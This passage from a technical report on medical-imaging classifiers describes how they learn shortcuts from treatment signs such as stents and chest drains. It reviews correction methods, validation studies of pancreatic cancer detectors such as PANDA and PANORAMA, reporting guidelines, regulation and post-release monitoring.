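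But rebalancing alone did nearly as well on the chest X-rays. Its AUC of 0.84 varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so the results don't show that the 0.85 from combining it with distance correlation is better. The combination's advantage is clearest on the retinal scans, where the cue was artificial. Sex was still fairly easy to guess after rebalancing, but this didn't make the classifier noticeably worse.

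Distance correlation helped little on the chest X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. One likely reason is that when disease and cue almost always occur together, the features that correctly predict one have to be related to those that predict the other, so penalising that relationship conflicts with accurate prediction. This doesn't explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing.

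These methods need a label for the cue on every training image. The benchmark tested one known cue at a time, and none of the cues was a treatment sign. The 5% of exceptions came from large collections, so there were probably many more of them than the 100 untreated tumour scans in the example.

### Learning from a teacher with clean data

When clean images are scarce, developers can use them to train a small "teacher" network that then guides a "student" network trained on the biased collection. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, did this at several depths of the network:

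1. Choose a small set of images without the cue, with equal numbers of diseased and disease-free patients, and remove it from the student's training data.
2. Train the teacher on this set and freeze it.
3. Attach small classifiers to layers inside both networks, so that each layer gives its own probability of disease.
4. Train the student on the biased images, penalising wrong diagnoses and differences between its probabilities and the teacher's at each depth.
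5. After each pass through the data, retrain the student's small classifiers while the rest of the student stays fixed.

The penalty has the form:

loss = classification loss + sum, over the chosen layers, of the difference between student and teacher

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Matching the layers is meant to stop the student from becoming confident for the wrong reason early in the network.

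The main test was on pneumothorax, with 2,914 X-rays from CheXpert. The researchers gave the teacher 20% of them and added to the rest an artificial cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly. The sensitivity gap in the table is the difference in sensitivity between patients who fit the training pattern and those who contradict it.

| Artificial cue | Sensitivity gap, ordinary training | Sensitivity gap, with teacher | AUC at another hospital, ordinary training | AUC at another hospital, with teacher |
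|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise across the image | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in a random place | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

At the other hospital, the student did about as well as a network trained on images without any added cue, which had an AUC of 0.74. When the researchers matched only the final outputs of the two networks, the sensitivity gap for the fixed square was 0.66. Matching 5 of the 17 intermediate layers worked about as well as matching all of them.

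Ordinary training on the biased images could not separate the cue from the disease, so part of the improvement comes from simply having clean images. In a version where the fixed square matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, group DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training (a gap of 0.98 compared with 0.91). But Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without tuning them for these data, and group DRO is sensitive to them.

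The method needs few clean images. On skin photographs, a teacher trained on only 56 images substantially reduced the bias. A teacher trained at a different hospital also helped, but needed more images. The tumour-scan collection contains 100 untreated tumour scans, so the teacher set could have 200 scans, although this would leave only treated tumours for training the student.

If the cue is obvious, the teacher's training data must be almost free of it. When Boland and colleagues added the noise or the fixed square to the scans of just 5% of the teacher's diseased patients, the student performed noticeably worse. A square in a random place did little harm even at 15%. A few early stents in the teacher's scans might therefore matter, although a stent varies in position more than the fixed square does. Most of the cues in this study were artificial. On synthetic brain scans with a subtle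 change in shape as the cue, the method reduced the sensitivity gap, but the gap remained larger than with training on unbiased scans.

### Using a language model to find suspect features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the cue for the developers. They used 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so either the disease or the drain could be used to predict the training labels.

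They began with a frozen foundation model for chest X-rays and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down the foundation model's output into 12,288 simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays on which it was most active, with the active areas marked but no drain labels.

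The researchers tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model about the link between drains and pneumothorax and asked it to find tubes, and it selected 24 features. In the second, they asked only for features that were not themselves evidence of pneumothorax, and it selected 38, including 18 of the previous 24. The remaining 20 features included heart monitor leads, text and image borders, so the second set of instructions could find cues that nobody had named.

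Fel and colleagues then used the selected features as substitute labels, sorting 600 X-rays by how strongly the suspect features appeared. They compared the foundation model's output for images with strong and weak signs of these features but the same diagnosis, which gave the directions in which the output changes when the cue changes. They trained a simple classifier on the output, penalising changes in its score along those directions.

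With ordinary training, the classifier was 33.3% accurate on the worst of the four groups. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and the classifiers corrected with the language model's features matched or exceeded that in several cases. The corrected classifiers did best when the researchers penalised several directions instead of one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle or because the features covered more than one cue.

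The experiment shows that the correction can undo much of the harm from the biased labels. But even the balanced classifier was not a useful pneumothorax detector, since guessing would get about 50% of each group right. Each group had only 25 test patients, so a result of 14 correct out of 25 has a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 76%.

The procedure also used drain labels to balance its data. The 600 X-rays included 150 from each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and the researchers chose their settings on a validation set balanced in the same way. A developer with such a set could retrain the last layer on it directly. The language model would be more useful if the method also worked on an unbalanced collection, without drain labels for choosing the settings.

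### Cues that remain and information that is lost

The methods differ in how much developers must know about the cue before they start.

| Method | Must the cue be known in advance? | What the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Scans from before treatment | No, only that treatment could be a cue | Dates of scans and first treatment |
| Matching or excluding patients | Yes, at least the treatment involved | Treatment history of every patient |
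| Reweighting and group DRO | Yes | Cue and diagnosis for every training image |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes | A small set in which cue and diagnosis are not linked |
| Lesion outlines | No | An outline of each visible lesion |
| Separating cue and disease | Yes | Cue and diagnosis for every training image |
| Specialist teacher | Partly, to choose clean images | A small set without the cue |
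| Features chosen by a language model | No, with the general instructions | In the experiment, drain labels for balancing and validation |

Even methods that do not need a named cue in training need some contradictory cases for testing whether they worked. If the validation set has the same bias as the training set, choosing settings by overall accuracy will tend to favour a version of the model that still uses the shortcut.

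Balancing one cue can leave another predictive. Suppose the developers label stents but overlook infusion ports, which appear in 40% of tumour scans and 1% of the others. If ports and stents are independent within each class, a port still has a likelihood ratio of 40 after the stents are balanced. The network may then rely more on ports, just as the networks of Hill and colleagues began using a new cue when the researchers removed an old one. Müller and Berens acknowledge that controlling one confounder does not rule out other shortcuts. Developers therefore need to search for cues again after each correction.

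Removing a cue can also remove information that doctors need. Large tumours are more likely to have led to treatment, so size helps to predict whether a patient has been treated. A network trained to remove all information about treatment may therefore lose some information about size. The risk is greater after surgery, because a recurrence often grows at the edge of the cavity, and a classifier has to recognise the cavity to classify the tissue beside it. For these patients, developers could record treatment as a separate input or train a separate classifier instead of trying to remove the signs of treatment.

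A successful correction can also lower accuracy on the original held-out set. In the tumour-scan example, a classifier that ignores the treatment sign is 87.5% accurate on that set, compared with 94% for the one that relies on it.

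## What validation before and during clinical use must show

Relying on signs of treatment can raise a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, so developers also need evidence from patients at the same point in their care as those it will be used for.

### Matching the patients to the purpose

A tumour classifier could have at least three uses, and a study that supports one of them may say little about the others.

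| Use | Patients the study needs | Result that would expose reliance on treatment signs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours before diagnosis | Everyone scanned in a set period and not yet treated for the cancer, followed for long enough to reveal missed tumours | Lower sensitivity in patients without a stent, or frequent false alarms in people with a stent for another disease |
| Triage, or moving urgent scans to the front of the queue | Every scan in the queue, including those of treated patients | Treated patients ranked ahead of untreated patients with a new finding |
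| Follow-up after treatment | Treated patients with and without a recurrence, confirmed by biopsy or later scans | Low specificity, or an AUC near 0.5 |

For the first use, it is better to include patients with stents and report their results separately. Leaving them out would test how well the classifier recognises lesions when no stent is present, but not how it handles a patient who arrives with a stent for gallstones.

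In triage, overall sensitivity can be misleading because it includes flags on findings that doctors have already treated. Sensitivity for findings that were new at the time of the scan is the useful figure.

### PANDA and 20,530 consecutive patients

Pancreatic cancer is a good test of whether developers can meet this standard, because many patients have stents and Suman and colleagues had already raised the effect of stents on research. The largest study is *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023). Its system, PANDA, is designed to detect tumours and other lesions of the pancreas on CT scans taken without a contrast agent. Hospitals take many such scans for other reasons, but radiologists had long considered it impossible to detect pancreatic cancer on them.

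The developers trained PANDA on 3,208 patients from one Shanghai centre. They excluded anyone with a history of abdominal treatment, and they report that patients and controls had similar scan settings, which removes one source of shortcuts. PANDA first locates the pancreas, and it was trained on outlines of the lesions as well as on the diagnosis. Each of these steps makes a shortcut less likely, but none rules one out on its own.

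PANDA's developers first tested it on 291 patients from their own centre, then on pre-treatment scans from 5,337 patients at nine other hospitals. In the second test, it distinguished the most common form of pancreatic cancer from everything else with a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 95.7%. They excluded scans spoiled by metal stents, but scans showing plastic stents, or metal ones that caused few streaks, could remain. The main results are not reported separately for patients with and without stents.

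Another test, closer to clinical use, covered 16,420 people who had a suitable scan at the Shanghai hospital in December 2021, whether for a health check, in an emergency, as outpatients or on a ward. The researchers had excluded 12% of the original 18,654 consecutive people, including those treated for abdominal cancer and those with poor images. PANDA flagged a lesion in all 44 people with the common cancer and identified it as cancer in 42, a sensitivity of 95.5%. Its specificity was 99.8%, and 56% of its cancer flags were correct. Its sensitivity for lesions of any kind was lower, at 84.6%, mostly because it missed small benign cysts.

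The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for detecting lesions across all 20,530 consecutive patients. Both figures are higher than in the first round, and the specificity is the same as in the second round, when the developers tested an upgraded version on 4,110 people. The 99.9% excludes false alarms that turned out to be other disease in or near the pancreas.

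This is strong evidence that PANDA doesn't mainly detect treated patients. More than half of the people in the first round had come for a health check, and a system that relied on stents or surgical cavities could hardly have done so well after the researchers excluded people treated for abdominal cancer. But doctors had already recognised 43 of the 44 cancers at the visit when the patient was scanned. Some of those patients may have had a stent for jaundice, which the exclusion rule might not count as cancer treatment.

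The most telling cases are the 31 lesions, five of them cancers, that doctors had missed and PANDA found across the two rounds. These lesions were unknown and so untreated, which means PANDA can't have found them from signs of their treatment. One of the cancers was a 1.5 cm neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer type, in a 57-year-old who then had surgery intended to cure it. Only two were the common form of pancreatic cancer, too few to estimate a sensitivity.

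A separate test on chest scans is harder to interpret. These scans often stop partway down the pancreas, and in some patients the tumour was outside the image. PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients with the common cancer whose tumour was not visible. Cao and colleagues attribute this to secondary signs, such as a pancreatic duct widened behind the blockage, and show an example. A widened duct is a lesion sign, so using it is legitimate. But patients had these chest scans up to 20 days after the scan used for diagnosis, and some could have had a stent by then. Comparing detection rates in patients with and without a stent would show whether PANDA was relying on stents.

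### PANORAMA and the Kobe models

PANORAMA, the public competition described earlier, used scans with a contrast agent. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) reports its main results. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and kept the test scans from the developers, who trained the system on 2,224 patients. On 1,130 test patients from the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, 406 of whom had cancer, the system's AUC was 0.92. OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* gives the sensitivity as 85.7% and the specificity as 83.5%. In a subset of 391 patients, the AUC was 0.92 for the system and 0.88 for a group of 68 radiologists.

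PANORAMA's selection rules exclude patients who had already been treated for pancreatic cancer or had it confirmed by a tissue sample. This removes surgical cavities and the effects of chemotherapy, but the rules don't mention stents. The training data also include 194 scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon and 80 from the US government collection of normal scans. Mahmood and colleagues could tell these two collections apart using only image noise. The risk that a classifier learns such differences is smaller here because these scans make up only about 12% of the public training set, and some of the Decathlon patients count as negative.

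Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* that each competing algorithm had to mark suspicious areas on the scan as well as give a score, but the published study does not evaluate these marks. Checking them would help detect shortcuts by showing whether high scores came with a mark on the tumour or elsewhere. Hunsaker and colleagues also point out that the median tumour was 30.7 mm across and that only 6% were at the earliest stage, so the study provides little evidence about the tumours that screening most needs to find.

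Cancer was also far more common in the test set than it would be in screening. At the sensitivity and specificity above, about 74% of flags in the test set were correct. Hunsaker and colleagues put the prevalence among people with a strong family history at about 1.56%. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 8% of flags would be correct.

In June 2026, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Kobe University published two models in *Radiology*, one for scans with contrast and one for scans without. Each model estimates whether there is a mass, whether the pancreas has shrunk, whether its main duct has widened and whether the duct has narrowed, then combines these four estimates into a probability of cancer. A stent could therefore affect that probability only by changing one or more of the estimates, for example if the model mistook the stent for part of a mass.

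Kobe University's press release *AI（人工知能）を用いて造影・非造影CT画像から膵癌を高精度に検出する深層学習モデルを開発* (2026) says that the test scans came from nine hospitals that had supplied no training data. The test with contrast included 190 patients, and the test without contrast included 187. Fujifilm, which sells imaging software, supported the work. *Can AI Enhance Non-Contrast and Contrast-Enhanced CT Detection of Pancreatic Cancer?* (Hall, 2026) reports a comparison with six doctors. With contrast, the model's sensitivity was 99% and the doctors' average was 88.9%. Without contrast, the figures were 84% and 53.4%. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* reports that the models' specificity was lower than the doctors'.

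The abstract reproduced in cancer.fr's *Deep Learning Detection of Direct and Indirect Imaging Findings* gives a sensitivity of 86% without contrast for tumours of 20 mm or less, compared with 41.1% for the doctors. The model found small tumours about as often as tumours in general. We would expect this if it relied on changes in the duct, which can appear before a mass is visible, or on any other cue that doesn't depend on tumour size. The abstract does not mention stents or earlier treatment. One published example is reassuring because the patient's earlier treatment had been for a different tumour. He was an 83-year-old man under observation after stomach tumour surgery, and his scan showed a narrowed and widened duct but no mass. He had cancer at its earliest stage.

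### Scans from before the diagnosis

The cleanest way to exclude signs of a cancer's treatment is to use scans taken months or years before its diagnosis. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies published up to September 2025, including Cao's. Pooled sensitivity was 92% and specificity 96%. In the studies with scans from 3 to 36 months before diagnosis, sensitivity was 73% (95% confidence interval 69% to 77%) and specificity 92% (75% to 98%).

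Tumours are smaller before diagnosis, and some may not be visible at all, so the difference of 19 percentage points does not measure shortcut learning. In one of the 15 studies, sensitivity was 69% on scans taken before diagnosis but 54% on those taken more than a year before it, as we would expect if tumours are harder to see on earlier scans. The 73% is therefore more useful as evidence that classifiers can find many pancreatic cancers before treatment has left any sign.

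A later study supports this. The ASCO Post's *AI model enables earlier detection of pancreatic cancer on routine CT scans* describes a system called REDMOD, which was trained and tested on 219 scans from people who later developed pancreatic cancer and 1,243 from people who did not. HealthDay's *AI model IDs pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma at prediagnostic stage* reports an AUC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 73%, compared with 39% for radiologists, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Specificity was 81% and 88% in two other sets of patients. These figures are weaker than PANDA's, but detecting cancer this long before diagnosis is harder.

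The table compares the studies. PANDA's figures are for identifying the common form of pancreatic cancer.

| Test | Patients | Rule on earlier treatment | Rule on stents | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, nine hospitals | 5,337 | Scans from before treatment only | Excluded if metal spoiled the image | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| Cao and colleagues, first consecutive round | 16,420 | No abdominal cancer treatment | Poor images excluded | 95.5% | 99.8% |
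| Alves and colleagues | 1,130 | No pancreatic cancer treatment | None stated | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Kobe University, with contrast | 190 | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | 99% | Below doctors' |
| Kobe University, without contrast | 187 | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | 84% | Below doctors' |
| Ding and colleagues, all 15 studies | Pooled | Varies | Varies | 92% | 96% |
| Ding and colleagues, 3 to 36 months before diagnosis | Pooled | Before diagnosis | Before diagnosis | 73% | 92% |

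Ding and colleagues rated more than half of the 15 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected patients. Studies at several hospitals also found lower sensitivity than studies at one, by a margin that would reduce a sensitivity of 92% to about 86%. This comparison is rough, partly because the paper's table lists PANDA as a single-centre Taiwanese study with 551 training patients, apparently repeating the details of another study.

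Developers can therefore avoid the failure in the tumour-scan example by restricting a collection to scans from before treatment, and can still train a classifier that finds most pancreatic cancers. However, none of these papers reports the simple comparison that would measure the effect of early stents. *Deep learning-based automatic detection of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma ≤ 2 cm*, for example, excluded patients with earlier pancreatic surgery or chemotherapy, but those criteria do not exclude a patient whose only treatment is a new stent.

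### What a randomised trial can reveal

All these studies applied a classifier to existing scans. A review from October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, found no evidence that using such a system leads to earlier diagnosis, more successful surgery or longer survival. To show such benefits, researchers have to let the classifier affect some patients' care and compare those patients with similar ones whose doctors did not use it.

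One such trial in breast screening, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a classifier gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

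*The Lancet* published the trial's results on cancers that appeared between screening rounds in January 2026. The group screened with AI had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI was not worse by the trial's standard, but the trial did not show that it was better on this measure. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer examinations to read.

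The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so a difference between the groups can't come from comparing treated patients with healthy volunteers. It also counted cancers that screening had missed, which a test on archived scans may never reveal. Nearly all the women had come for routine screening, so a classifier that depended on signs of treatment would have given radiologists little help.

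But the trial tested radiologists working with the classifier, and they may have corrected its errors. MASAI also included some women who had previously had breast cancer. If surgical clips raised their scores, a second radiologist would mainly have read more of their examinations, barely changing the overall results. If the absence of clips lowered other women's scores, a single radiologist might still have seen the tumour. To look for a shortcut, researchers would need to compare the classifier's own scores for women with and without earlier surgery, separately for those with and without cancer. Randomising who gets the classifier doesn't replace this comparison, because clips aren't randomly assigned.

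### Reporting guidelines and regulation

Three reporting guidelines apply to this research: CLAIM for AI in medical imaging, TRIPOD+AI (2024) for prediction models and STARD-AI (2025) for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under all three, researchers should report how they chose their patients. TRIPOD+AI is the most relevant to treatment signs because it also covers any treatment that patients had received and how the researchers dealt with it. It includes results in important subgroups as well. Because these guidelines are standards for reporting, a paper can meet them in full even if its patients were badly chosen.

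Papers often don't meet reporting standards. Ding and colleagues applied the 42-item version of the CLAIM checklist to their 15 studies, and the scores ranged from 17 to 34.5, with PANDA's the highest. Only two studies had made their data public, and none had released its trained model, so other researchers could not easily run a stent comparison that a study had left out. Studies rated good on another quality scale, METRICS, had a pooled sensitivity of 90.0%, close to the 90.8% in those rated moderate.

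Regulators can require more than guidelines for authors do. In the United States, the rules for software that flags urgent scans require a test set with enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. These include subgroups defined by clinically relevant confounders, which could include a chest drain, but the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide which confounders matter. In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices, which will not be legally binding even in its final form. It recommends data that represent the intended patients, results by subgroup and a plan for monitoring performance after release.

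The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. Article 10 requires that training and test data be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative of the people on whom doctors will use it, and that developers examine the data for biases. A developer who trained a first-diagnosis classifier mostly on treated patients would struggle to meet that requirement. The Act also requires monitoring after release. Its rules for AI in medical devices did not yet bind manufacturers in late 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Existing EU law on medical devices already required manufacturers to monitor their products in use.

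None of these texts contains an instruction for developers to compare patients with and without a treatment sign. A general duty to examine bias or report results by subgroup leads to this comparison only if someone first recognises that the classifier could use the sign as a cue.

### Monitoring after release

A classifier that relies on treatment signs can get better or worse without any change to its software. If surgeons start operating without first placing a stent, fewer tumour patients will have stents and the classifier will miss more tumours. If doctors place more stents for gallstones, false alarms will increase. If a hospital starts receiving patients from other cancer centres, it will see more treated tumours, and the classifier's sensitivity will seem to improve.

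Overall accuracy may not reflect any of this. Suppose a hospital uses the classifier from the tumour-scan example, which flags exactly the patients with a treatment sign. At first, 80 of every 100 tumour patients have been treated before their scan. The hospital then starts scanning people earlier and takes on a large health-check programme.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
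| Tumour patients with a treatment sign | 80 | 40 |
| Tumour patients without one | 20 | 60 |
| Tumour-free people with a treatment sign | 18 | 18 |
| Tumour-free people without one | 882 | 1,882 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.1% |

The classifier now misses three times as many tumours, but its accuracy has barely changed because the extra healthy people are easy to classify. The share of scans it flags has fallen from 9.8% to 2.9%, which staff could easily attribute to the health-check programme.

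Sensitivity is also harder to measure in a clinic than in a study. Patients flagged by the classifier get further tests, but a missed tumour may not be diagnosed until a year later, at another hospital. Until then, the miss counts as a correct result. A hospital can reduce this problem by linking the classifier's scores to a cancer registry and calculating sensitivity separately for patients who had no sign of treatment when they were scanned. It can also record the reason for each scan and watch for changes in how often doctors use stents or drains.

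Updates need the same checks, because new training cases can introduce new cues. After PANDA's first round on consecutive patients, its developers retrained it on its own errors and on cases of acute pancreatitis. The new version produced over 80% fewer false alarms with no loss of sensitivity. In the United States, a manufacturer can get a plan for such updates approved in advance. The plan would be a good place to require a new comparison of patients with and without treatment signs.

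*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* describes how researchers at the University of Tokyo Hospital evaluated CXR-AID, commercial Fujifilm software that doctors there had used since April 2023. On X-rays of patients lying down, the software detected 34 of 50 cases of pneumothorax with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). It was therefore about as sensitive in untreated patients as in treated ones, unlike several of the classifiers described earlier.

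With so few patients, the true difference could still be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. A tube also removes air, so treated pneumothoraces may have been smaller and harder to see, which could hide some reliance on the tube. Sensitivity was 97% for pneumothoraces over 35 mm and 45% for smaller ones. External medical devices caused two of the 19 false alarms.

None of the studies described above documents a patient harmed because a classifier relied on treatment signs. The studies were not designed to detect such harm, which would be easy to overlook because it would look like an ordinary missed tumour or late diagnosis. To trace it to a shortcut, investigators would need the classifier's score for the earlier scan, evidence that the tumour was visible on that scan, and a test of whether adding a treatment sign to the image would have raised the score enough to flag it.
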